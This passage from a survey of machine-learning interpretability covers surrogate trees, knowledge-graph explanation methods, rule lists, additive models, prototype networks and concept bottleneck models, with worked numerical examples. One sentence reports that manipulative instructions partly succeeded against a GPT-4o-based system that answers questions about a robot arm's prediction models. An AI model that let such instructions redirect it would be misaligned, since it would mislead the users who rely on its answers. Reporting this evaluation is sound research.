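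Panigutti and colleagues illustrate step 2 with a patient who has these codes:

| Visit | Codes | After deleting group 276 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276.1, 276.2 | none |
| 2 | 276.4, 530.1 | 530.1 |
| 3 | 507, 530 | 507, 530 |
| 4 | 276.2, 530.19 | 530.19 |

Deleting each of the seven different codes independently would allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations. In many of them, closely related codes would remain, and the network could still infer much of the deleted code's information from them. Deleting whole groups leaves 2³ = 8 combinations, each of which tests a distinct set of conditions. But the tree may be unable to distinguish codes that are always deleted together, so a rule that names 276.4 may really depend on 276.2.

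The tree also needs one number per code instead of a sequence of visits. For each code, the method adds ½ if it appeared in the last visit, ¼ if it appeared in the one before, and so on. One published rule requires code 584.5, a form of acute kidney failure, to have a value above 0.12. For that patient, this means the code appeared in at least one of the last three visits.

Panigutti and colleagues explained predictions for 1,000 intensive-care patients. They measured fidelity on artificial patients that they had kept out of the tree's training, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and superfluous diagnoses:

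| Similar patients (*k*) | Ontology in steps 1 and 2 | Ontology in step 1 only | No ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The ontology helped considerably with 10 or 30 similar patients but made almost no difference with 50. With 10, using it only to find similar patients was worse than not using it at all, so the gain came from deleting groups of codes. Part of this gain may reflect an easier test, because deleting codes in groups produces less varied artificial patients than changing every code independently, and a tree can imitate the network more easily on less varied cases. The trees also agreed with Doctor AI on 98 to 100 percent of labels for the patient in question, but a tree that predicted no diagnosis at all would have scored 96 percent, because the network predicted only ten of 272 diagnosis groups.

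Doctor AI was not a good predictor on these data. Its top ten predictions contained 35 percent of the diagnoses that followed, compared with 38 percent for a list of the patient's most frequent earlier diagnoses. Panigutti and colleagues accept this because their aim is to explain the network, not to predict disease. A faithful explanation of such a network should sometimes look medically wrong, because an ontology that made every rule look medically sensible would hide the network's mistakes.

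One can also measure directly how far a model differs from domain knowledge. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability* (2024) proposes extracting rules from a trained diabetes predictor and comparing them with the rules of a clinical protocol. For each patient, the method finds the rule that applies in each set and calculates how similar the two are. Because the protocol is not used to produce the explanation, a low similarity can alert a doctor that the model departs from accepted practice.

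### Explaining predictions within a knowledge graph

In link prediction, a model fills in missing facts in a knowledge graph. Most of these models learn a list of numbers for every entity and relation, and use these numbers to score possible facts. To complete "Alice, speaks, ?", the model scores every candidate language and ranks them. An explanation consists of the training facts that most affected the result. Since the model learned from these facts, the explanation does not need an outside source of knowledge.

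*Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues, 2025) gives common definitions that cover the existing methods. A *necessary* explanation is a small set of facts whose removal, followed by retraining, worsens the prediction's rank as much as possible. A *sufficient* explanation is a small set that preserves the rank when the model trains on that set alone. In both cases, an explanation should be short and have a strong effect, and these goals can conflict. If removing one fact lowers a prediction from rank 1 to rank 16, and removing two other facts lowers it to rank 31, neither explanation is better on both length and effect.

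Some methods look for explanations with logical rules. AnyBURL, a program that learns such rules, samples paths from the graph and generalises them. Lonardi and colleagues give an example with two steps:

- Alice, lives in, Netherlands
- Netherlands, language is, Dutch

Replacing the names by variables gives the rule

lives_in(*X*, *A*) ∧ language_is(*A*, *Y*) → speaks(*X*, *Y*).

With *X* = Alice, *A* = Netherlands and *Y* = Dutch, the rule predicts that Alice speaks Dutch. The rule's confidence is the proportion of cases meeting its conditions for which its conclusion also holds. If 50 cases in the graph meet the conditions and the conclusion holds for 40 of them, the confidence is 0.8.

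This path is a good reason to believe that Alice speaks Dutch, but another model may have reached the same conclusion differently. To test whether a model relied on the fact "Alice, lives in, Netherlands", researchers can remove it, retrain the model and check where it ranks Dutch. If Dutch drops from first to fifth place, the model depended on the fact. If Dutch stays first, the model may have inferred the language from something else, such as Alice's employer.

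Lonardi and colleagues ran this kind of test on 50 facts that ComplEx, a widely used link-prediction model, had ranked first. They removed the explanations that different algorithms proposed and retrained the model:

| Algorithm | Mean number of facts removed | Predictions still ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 3.92 | 72 |
| Kelpie, limited to one fact | 1 | 78 |
| Data Poisoning | 1 | 80 |
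| AnyBURL Explainer | 1 | 86 |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 96 |

After the facts in even the most effective explanations were removed, 72 percent of the predictions still ranked first, so those facts were not necessary for that ranking. The algorithms may have chosen the wrong facts, or the graph may have contained other facts that supported the same conclusion. The sample is small, and Lonardi and colleagues offer the test as an illustration of how to evaluate such methods.

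Sufficiency is harder to test, because a model cannot learn meaningful numbers from a handful of facts. One solution is to train a graph neural network, which passes information along the links of a graph, to imitate the original model, and then to extract a connected subgraph as the explanation. This method keeps the numbers for more distant entities fixed, but those numbers come from training on the whole graph, so they may still carry information from facts the test was meant to exclude. Kelpie instead gives the facts about one entity to other entities and checks whether the model makes the same prediction for them. The resulting explanation can be incomplete. If the graph links Paris to Île-de-France, Île-de-France to France and France to Europe, the full path explains why Paris is in Europe, but Kelpie's approach can return only the first link.

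A successful removal test shows what the model depends on, but it doesn't show what happens in the world. In an example from Lonardi and colleagues, a recorded interaction between two drugs raises the model's score for "drug A treats disease C". Only laboratory experiments could show whether the interaction improves the treatment.

### Building an ontology from a model's behaviour

Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, reverse the usual order. They first measure how an image classifier reacts to the removal of concepts, and then build an ontology from the measurements. OCCAM, which appeared in May 2026, needs only the classifier's outputs. A language model that accepts images proposes concepts for a picture, such as "beak" or "feathers". A segmentation model outlines each one, and an inpainting model removes it and fills the gap. The score of a concept *k* in image *x* is

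*s*(*x*, *k*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *k*),

where *f* is the classifier's confidence in its original prediction. If removing the beak lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.60, the beak's score is 0.30.

OCCAM stores images, classes, concepts and scores as a knowledge graph. A language model can then query the graph for each concept's average effect on a class and write a report. This is one answer to Qi's question about computer vision. However, the graph does not make the individual measurements more accurate.

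Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM with CE-FAM, a method that uses the classifier's inner layers. They removed the regions each method found and measured how much the classifier's confidence fell. For ResNet-50, the average loss was 47 percent with OCCAM and 44 percent with CE-FAM. The largest loss per image averaged 94 percent with OCCAM and 84 percent with CE-FAM. OCCAM also found usable regions in 99.6 percent of the images, compared with 82 percent for CE-FAM.

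The size of the image region a concept covers complicates these results. In one of OCCAM's reports, the classifier seems to rely on "parrot", "macaw" and "plumage" much more than on "beak" and "eye". But removing a parrot usually removes the whole bird, including its beak and eyes, so a large drop does not identify which property mattered. The comparison with CE-FAM excluded only regions that covered at least 99 percent of the image. Russo and colleagues did correct for size in a separate experiment on classifiers that match images with text. There, hair influenced how all the classifiers recognised volleyball, and smiling faces influenced some of them. If these results hold up, the models use associations that are false of the domain, since players' hair and smiles are not part of the definition of volleyball.

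Inpainting may also leave traces that affect the classifier. Russo and colleagues argue against this because the edited images, taken together, are statistically very similar to the originals, but an individual image could still have a visible flaw.

To test whether the ontology helps, they gave a language model the same measurements as plain text, as a structured list or as an ontology, and had it write reports on five classes. Thirty non-expert raters gave the reports average scores of 4.55 out of 5 for plain text, 4.33 for the list and 4.70 for the ontology. Four language models acting as judges also preferred the reports written from the ontology, by a wider margin on average. But the raters judged how well each report fitted a set of images, which a report can do well without describing how the classifier works.

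### When the graph only words the explanation

An ontology can also rephrase another method's explanation. *Semantic Reasoning from Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2021) describes ReEx, which collects feature attributions for many predictions, selects the highest-scoring features and reasons about them with a domain ontology. Any errors in the attributions remain, and replacing a term with a more general one can introduce another error. For example, if a model reacts to sparrows but the explanation mentions birds, a reader may wrongly expect the model to react to ducks.

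Other ontologies describe explanations themselves. Confalonieri and Guizzardi count this among the main roles of ontologies in the field, because designers need a shared vocabulary for what a system should explain and to whom. They review a pattern by Tiddi and colleagues that divides an explanation into an event, a theory, a situation and a condition. Chari and colleagues extended this pattern into the Explanation Ontology, which distinguishes nine types of explanation and links them to users' questions and to the methods that can answer those questions. *Explanation Ontology in Action* (2020) shows designers how to use it in a clinical setting. Two of the ontology's types roughly match the difference between explaining a model and explaining its domain. A trace-based explanation reports the steps a system took, while a scientific explanation draws on research findings. Labelling an explanation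 "trace-based" makes clear what kind of evidence it needs, but does not ensure that the trace is accurate.

Language models have made it easier to turn such stored knowledge into answers. *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* (Bayer, Lohr and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for a robot arm that places screws into holes. Several models predict whether a placement will succeed. A knowledge graph records the tasks, datasets and models, along with the models' results and existing explanations of them, such as Shapley values. When a user asks a question, the language model GPT-4o picks the relevant classes and entries in the graph, follows their links until it has enough information, and writes an answer.

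Twenty people with professional experience in AI rated its answers for helpfulness, understandability, structure and length. They rated one set of answers from a developer's viewpoint and another from a factory worker's. Most ratings were in the middle to upper range, with more variation in those given from the worker's viewpoint. Bayer and colleagues had already checked the answers for factual errors, so the ratings measured only how the answers were presented. The study did not test whether the stored explanations describe the prediction models correctly, or whether actual factory workers understand the answers.

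Bayer and colleagues also asked the system 24 difficult questions. It did well on questions that combined several tasks, models and datasets when the graph contained the necessary information. But it often offered help with actions it could not perform, and some instructions designed to manipulate it partly succeeded. When asked which task was easier, it chose picking up screws over placing them, partly because it treated the absence of prediction models for picking in the graph as evidence that picking was easier.

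## What do rules, additive models and prototypes make visible?

The surrogate trees in the previous section could give reasons that the network had not used. A model interpretable by design avoids this problem because it computes its predictions with the same rules or curves that a person reads. But it may be less accurate than a complex model, and its readable parts are useful only if they correspond to properties that people recognise.

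### The argument for replacing black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment should rest on interpretable models rather than black boxes explained afterwards. A black box is a model too complicated for people to follow, or one that its owner keeps secret. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere could replace it, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, and users cannot tell where.

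Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data. The complexity of COMPAS also makes mistakes more likely. It needs more than 130 factors, and if clerks mistype 1 percent of them, most questionnaires contain an error.

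Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, disputing the usual defence of black boxes, that they are more accurate. The claim applies mainly to structured data, meaning tables whose columns are already interpretable. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions significantly.

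Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate, readable models in many fields. The *Rashomon set* contains all models whose accuracy is close to the best. It is often large, because many models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model, though this isn't guaranteed, and finding one can be computationally hard.

The Rashomon effect also limits what a readable model can show. The model's rules or curves explain its own predictions, but an equally accurate model may use other features, just as retraining can change which feature a credit model relies on most.

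Rudin's position is harder to defend when the black box really is better. *Stop comparing spells*, which defends transparent reasoning in medicine, describes two hypothetical models that predict cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five well-understood measurements and detects 75 percent of cases, while the other combines hundreds of variables and detects 85 percent. The article argues that such gaps often reflect too little work on the interpretable model. But if the gap remained after that work, refusing the better model could lead to deaths. Rudin's proposed rule would allow the black box in that case, because it bans one only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

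### Rule lists and sparse trees

A *rule list* is a series of if-then rules, and the first rule that applies determines the prediction. Rudin gives one that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
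3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On these data, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS. CORELS finds the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS skips large groups of lists that it can prove do not contain the best one. It solved the Florida problem in under a minute.

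The same trade-off applies to decision trees. Older algorithms choose one question at a time and may end up with 200 conditions where five would be enough. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) limited ordinary trees to six levels of questions in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, because deeper trees typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes.

Rule lists and trees make visible the thresholds a model applies to columns of the data, and combinations of these thresholds. One such threshold is "more than three prior offences". The algorithm chooses the threshold, but the column's meaning comes from whoever recorded the data. "Prior offences" counts entries in a criminal record, which depend partly on whom the police arrest.

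Even a short list can be misread. Suppose the third rule applies to a man of 40 with five prior offences. His age is irrelevant, because the first two rules also predict an arrest, so anyone with more than three prior offences gets the same prediction. But someone reading down the list would explain the prediction by his age, which ruled out the first two rules, as well as his record. *No silver bullet*, a reply to the case for interpretable models, argues that explanations read off trees and lists can contain any number of such unnecessary conditions. A program can find and remove them efficiently, so this is a reason to compute explanations for readable models too, rather than to prefer black boxes.

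### Additive models and the asthma patients

Rules change their answer abruptly at a threshold, whereas many risks rise gradually. A *generalized additive model* (GAM) gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. For the probability *p* of an event such as death, it has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *fₙ*(*xₙ*).

The left side is the *log-odds*, β₀ is a baseline, and each *f* is a curve learned from the data. If all the curves are straight lines, the model is logistic regression.

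Suppose a model of deaths from pneumonia has a baseline of −2, adds 1.2 for patients over 80 and adds −0.3 for asthma:

| Patient | Log-odds | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.0 | 12% |
| Over 80 | −2.0 + 1.2 = −0.8 | 31% |
| Over 80 with asthma | −0.8 − 0.3 = −1.1 | 25% |

The last figure is 1/(1 + *e*^1.1) ≈ 0.25. The contributions add up as log-odds, not as percentages, so the effect of asthma in percentage points depends on the patient's other features. It lowers the risk by six points for a patient over 80, but by only three, from 12 to 9 percent, for a patient at the baseline.

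The negative number for asthma reflects a real pattern in patient data, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. In a mid-1990s project, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed and which could safely recover at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but a rule-learning program trained on one of the project's datasets learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthma patients usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that relied on this pattern might have sent asthma patients home, without the treatment that had kept them alive.

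The researchers chose logistic regression, although it was less accurate. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they had no way of knowing what similar patterns the networks had learned.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to data from this project, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. They used a GAM that also includes curves for pairs of features, and kept the ten most useful of 1,035 possible pairs. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, which the original project's researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more intensive care.

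Because each feature has its own term, an expert can edit the model without retraining it. In the example above, deleting the asthma term raises the predicted risk for the patient over 80 from 25 to 31 percent, and setting it to +0.3 instead raises the risk to 38 percent. The expert cannot estimate the right value from the data, which contain too little about asthma patients who were not treated intensively. Deleting one term may also fix only part of the problem. If the patient's record lists chronic lung disease as well, the term for that disease still lowers the predicted risk.

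Additive models show the effect of each column as a curve, and the effect of a pair of columns as a heat map. In the pneumonia model, one heat map showed that cancer raised the risk most for the youngest patients. The curves can also reveal oddities in the data. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the hospitals had recorded every rate in this range as 0.

In terms of the four claims from the first section, the asthma column has the right name and the model uses it. But its curve combines the effects of the disease and the treatment, so it would be a mistake to read it as the effect of the disease alone. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves describe correlations and that adding or removing other features can change them. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) found that different algorithms for fitting GAMs can lead to different conclusions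 about the same data.

Large additive models are also difficult to read as a whole. Caruana and colleagues trained a model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They explained it by showing the six terms that most raised a given patient's risk.

### How much accuracy does readability cost?

The additive model with pairs was the most accurate of the models Caruana and colleagues tested on the pneumonia data. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

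Newer comparisons cover more datasets and stronger competitors. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, selected 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates for a public leaderboard that they continue to update. Models receive Elo ratings, as in chess. A lead of 400 points means that a model should win on about 91 percent of datasets, and a random forest with default settings has 1,000 points. *TabAbax* (2026) reports the standings in November 2026:

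| Model | All 51 datasets | Classification (38) | Regression (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model on the leaderboard | 1,957 | 1,929 | 2,395 |
| XGBoost | 1,359 | 1,365 | 1,444 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 1,185 | 1,183 |
| Linear model | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |

Classification means predicting a category, and regression means predicting a number. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used additive model with pairs, and XGBoost is a popular program that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Every row except the top one shows tuned models that combine several versions, so even the EBM in this table is harder to read than a single EBM.

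Judging by the ratings, XGBoost beats the EBM on about 59 percent of classification datasets and about 84 percent of regression datasets, although the regression ratings are less certain because they cover only 13 datasets. The small advantage in classification fits Rudin's claim fairly well, since the black boxes of 2018 included boosted trees like XGBoost. But the top models are now foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables, and the best of them should beat the EBM on about 97 percent of the classification datasets.

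Elo ratings measure how often a model wins, not by how much. The same leaderboard also reports how far the lowest error on each dataset lies below a given model's error. On average, the lowest error was 21 percent below the EBM's, 18 percent below XGBoost's and 34 percent below the linear model's. By this measure, the EBM did almost as well as XGBoost, but both were clearly behind the best model for each dataset.

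The performance lost by using a readable model also depends on the dataset and the kind of model. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored 0.70 out of 1 on one dataset, and XGBoost scored 0.72. On another dataset, logistic regression scored 0.48, a decision tree 0.84 and XGBoost 0.94. Billa and colleagues compared readable models on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were clearly best in regression, while most methods performed similarly in classification.

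Some of the remaining gap comes from interactions between features, which separate curves cannot express. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) lets a feature have different curves under different conditions, which a small tree selects. This narrowed the gap between ordinary GAMs and XGBoost by a median of 37 percent in regression and 31 percent in classification, but there are more curves to read.

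High accuracy on held-out data can also come from the wrong behaviour. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the pneumonia model scores well on test data partly because it treats asthma as protective. The asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive care as those in the training data. Such a model would suit an insurer who wants to predict deaths under existing care, but a hospital would need to repair it before using it to decide on treatment, and test accuracy alone doesn't reveal this difference.

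### From pixels to prototypes

Rules and additive models are readable because someone has already organised the data into meaningful columns, such as "age" and "asthma". Photographs have only pixel values, and a small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. A linear model could assign a weight to each number. Its arithmetic would be fully transparent, but the weights would not identify features such as a striped chest. The same pixel may belong to the chest in one photograph and to a fence in the next, so its weight has no stable meaning for the viewer. Using fewer pixels would not help, and Rudin writes that "sparsity in pixel space does not make sense".

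ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images instead. These stored parts are its *prototypes*. The network classifies a bird as follows:

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid of vectors, one for each patch.
2. For each prototype, the model measures the distance *d* between the prototype's vector and every patch's vector, and converts it into a similarity, log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε)), where ε is a small constant.
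3. It keeps each prototype's highest similarity.
4. It multiplies these similarities by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for each species.

*Beyond L2* (2026) gives this similarity formula. With ε = 0.0001, patches with squared distances of 3, 1 and 0.1 from a prototype have similarities of 0.29, 0.69 and 2.40, and the model keeps the highest, 2.40. A heat map shows where in the photograph the best match lies. In an example that Rudin reproduces, the model identifies a clay-coloured sparrow by matching its head, throat and feathers with those of other clay-coloured sparrows.

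Prototypes make concepts visible as image patches without names. The viewer sees two patches that the model treats as similar and has to work out what they have in common. The pair is more informative than a heat map alone, which gives the viewer nothing to compare the patch with.

However, showing only the best matches can mislead. Suppose a Savannah sparrow prototype has a similarity of 2.4, two Le Conte's sparrow prototypes have 2.0 and 1.9, and all the weights are 1. The model predicts Le Conte's sparrow, with a total of 3.9 against 2.4, although the single best match is the Savannah sparrow prototype. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) addresses this problem with explanations that are sufficient to guarantee the prediction.

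PIP-Net, which Nauta and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes how the network learns its prototypes. During training, it receives two altered versions of the same image, for example with different colours, and learns to assign matching patches to the same prototype. Each prototype then gets a presence score between 0 and 1, and a sparse set of positive weights turns these scores into a prediction. Kůr and colleagues therefore classify PIP-Net as a form of concept bottleneck model, although its prototypes still have no names.

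Rudin reports that prototype networks were about as accurate as the networks they were built from. This is weaker evidence than the tabular comparisons because it does not compare prototype networks with the strongest available image classifiers.

### Similar to the network, but not to the eye

In 2021, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that ProtoPNet can treat two image patches as similar even when they don't look alike to a person. Small, deliberately designed changes to an image could make the network match a prototype with an unrelated part of the picture. Even JPEG compression, which people barely notice, could disturb the matches. The explanation still describes the calculation correctly, because the network did use these similarities, but the viewer's interpretation, "this looks like that", is wrong in such cases.

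Later work has tried to measure or reduce this mismatch. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) reviews several approaches. Nauta and colleagues investigate which features, such as colour or texture, make two patches similar to the model. Ma and colleagues show several training examples for each prototype, which makes it easier to see what the examples share. Huang and colleagues introduce two scores, one for whether a prototype matches the same body part in different images and one for whether the match holds under small disturbances.

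*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) makes faulty prototypes easier to remove. It computes a Rashomon set, which here means many ProtoPNets that fit the training data about equally well. A user who notices a prototype that matches the background can switch to a model that does not use it, without retraining. The user still has to recognise the faulty prototype first.

*Engram Memory Network* (2026) selects prototypes that resemble the input more closely than those of competing methods, scoring on average 17 percent better than the best of them across five datasets. The two scores used are automatic and designed to approximate human judgements of similarity, so people still need to confirm the result.

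None of these repairs gives a prototype a reliable name. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that it is often unclear whether a similarity score reflects colour, shape or both. A model trained on images and text could describe a prototype as "a bird's head with orange and blue coloring", but this description would be another post-hoc explanation and might not match what the network computed. The survey suggests combining prototypes with the labelled concepts of concept bottleneck models.

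## How does a concept bottleneck model predict through named concepts?

Unlike the prototypes in the previous section, the concepts in a *concept bottleneck model* have names. The designer starts by choosing a list of concepts. The model then predicts a value for each one and computes its output from these values alone. Researchers built such models for faces and animals as early as 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. In 2020, Koh and colleagues revived the idea with a simple method for turning an ordinary network into a bottleneck model.

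### From photograph to concepts to species

Koh and colleagues write the model as

ŷ = *f*(*g*(*x*)).

In their notation, *g* turns the input *x* into a list of concept values, and the prediction head *f* turns this list into the prediction ŷ. (The first section used *g* for the head.) Building *g* involves resizing a layer of an existing network to have one neuron per concept, and penalizing any difference between a neuron's value and its concept's label during training. Training therefore requires examples with both concept labels and correct outputs, but the trained model needs only the photograph.

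Suppose such a model separates the two sparrows with two concepts and a linear head:

score = 3 × striped chest − 2 × warm-coloured chest − 0.5.

A positive score means Savannah sparrow and a negative one means Le Conte's sparrow. For a badly lit photograph of a Savannah sparrow, the model predicts 0.1 for the stripes and 0.3 for the warm colour:

3 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.8.

The model wrongly answers "Le Conte's sparrow", and the three terms show how it got there. A birdwatcher who can see the stripes changes the first value to 1, and the head recomputes the score:

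3 × 1 − 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.9.

This reverses the decision. The birdwatcher did not have to know the species or retrain the model. Interventions can also show which value caused an error. Setting the warm colour to 0 and leaving the stripes at 0.1 still gives the wrong answer, with a score of −0.2, so the missed stripes were the main problem.

Editing a concept value can change a concept bottleneck model's output only because the output depends on the concept values. Some other networks predict concepts as a side task and compute the output separately. In the bird experiments of Koh and colleagues, a network of this kind had the lowest error, 16.2 percent, but editing its concept values would not change its output.

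### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues compare three training regimes:

- **Independent.** Train *g* to predict the concept labels and, separately, train *f* on the true labels. In use, *f* receives the predictions of *g*, which it never saw in training.
- **Sequential.** Train *g* first, then train *f* on the predictions of *g*.
- **Joint.** Train both together to minimise task loss + λ × concept loss, where a loss measures how wrong the predictions are.

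The weight λ sets how much accurate concepts matter compared with accurate outputs. Suppose training could produce either model A, with a task loss of 0.30 and a concept loss of 0.50, or model B, with a task loss of 0.40 and a concept loss of 0.10. With λ = 1, the total losses are 0.80 for A and 0.50 for B, so B is the better solution. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 0.35 and 0.41, so A is better, even though its concepts are much less accurate. As λ approaches zero, the result is an ordinary network. A very large λ has the same effect as sequential training.

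The training regime also affects interventions. If *g* seldom predicts more than 0.6 for a striped chest, a sequentially trained head learns to treat 0.6 as strong evidence. When a person then enters 1, the head receives a value higher than almost any it was trained on. An independently trained head has learned from the same zeros and ones that a person would enter.

### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the regimes on two tasks. In the first, the model grades the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The dataset contains 36,369 X-rays. In the second, the CUB task, the model classifies birds into 200 species using 112 concepts.

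| Model | Knee: grade error | Knee: concept error | Birds: species error (%) | Birds: concept error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0 | 3.4 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3 | 3.4 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9 | 3.1 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5 | 9.3 |

The knee figures are root mean square errors, and the ordinary network's concept values come from linear probes. On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. On the birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. One likely reason is that radiologists use these same ten signs to assign the grade, while bird species also differ in ways that the 112 attributes don't cover.

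The researchers replaced predicted concept values with the recorded labels to simulate an expert's corrections. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the grade error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Bird identification also improved substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of concepts (all the wing colours formed one group, for example). They chose the groups in random order, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird in question.

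Independent models benefited most from corrections, as expected from their training. In a joint knee model with λ = 0.01, entering the true values slightly increased the error. Interventions also worked less well with a linear head than with a three-layer one, although both models had been about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain this. Task and concept accuracy do not predict how well corrections will work, so a developer who expects users to correct the model has to test corrections directly.

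Koh and colleagues also tested whether concepts make a model less dependent on the background. They pasted birds of each species onto that species' own type of background for training, then shuffled the pairings for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7 percent of the test birds, and the bottleneck models 48 to 50 percent. Several species share each concept, so each concept appears against many backgrounds, and the background is a weaker clue to the concept than to the species. The researchers caution that bottleneck models might not have this advantage with other concepts or other changes in the data.

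### Variants that need less retraining or fewer labels

Later designs try to recover the lost accuracy or avoid the cost of labelling. *Concept embedding models* (CEMs), which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, try to recover accuracy by giving the head more information about each concept. In an ordinary bottleneck, the head receives only one number about the striped chest. A CEM computes two vectors for each concept, one for its presence and one for its absence, and mixes them according to the predicted value. If the value is 0.1, the mixture is 0.1 times the presence vector plus 0.9 times the absence vector. The head predicts from these mixtures, and a person can intervene by setting the value to 0 or 1. The vectors can carry more detail than a single number, but Kůr and colleagues point out that they may also retain predictive information that the concept value doesn't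 show. This is a form of leakage, which the next section covers.

*Post-hoc bottlenecks* keep a trained network's representation, measure it along concept vectors like those used in TCAV, and train only a new head on the measurements. The result is a new model, whose predictions can differ from those of the original network. Some versions add unnamed neurons to make up for missing concepts. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) object in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that part of the prediction then no longer depends on anything a person can read.

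*Label-free bottlenecks* replace human annotators with models trained on images and text. The original version works as follows:

1. Ask a language model which visible features identify each class.
2. Let CLIP score how well each training image matches each feature's description.
3. Train a layer to predict these scores from the image.
4. Train a linear head that uses only a few of the scores for each class.

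*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares this design with similar ones. LaBo ("language in a bottle") feeds CLIP's scores directly to the head, so it has to run CLIP for every prediction. VLG-CBM uses Grounding DINO, a detector that draws a box around whatever a phrase describes, and discards doubtful detections. DN-CBM first extracts unnamed features with a sparse autoencoder and then finds names for them with CLIP, so the designer cannot choose the concepts. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives an overview that includes models that add structure to the list of concepts. These require a concept hierarchy, logical rules or a graph of relations, all of which an ontology could supply.

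Tapli and colleagues found that a label-free model can classify accurately with irrelevant concepts if its concept layer and head are both linear. If *z* is the network's representation, *C* the concept layer and *F* the head, the output is *F*(*Cz*), which equals (*FC*)*z*. With enough concepts, the product *FC* can be any linear classifier of *z*, whatever the concepts are called. Linear bottlenecks therefore reached over 85 percent accuracy on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs even when their concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. When a non-linear step was added to the concept layer, accuracy was roughly 25 percentage points lower with random strings than with relevant concepts.

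### Labels for a species instead of a photograph

All these models inherit the errors in their labels. The standard bird labels apply to a whole species, even when a photograph hides the feature. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* compared these labels with the original annotations of each photograph. The two sets agreed on about 82 percent of image-concept pairs, and on 84 percent when the annotator was certain. A model that matched the original annotations exactly would therefore have a concept accuracy of about 82 percent against the species labels. Bottleneck models often reach 95 percent, which is possible only if they infer typical features from the species.

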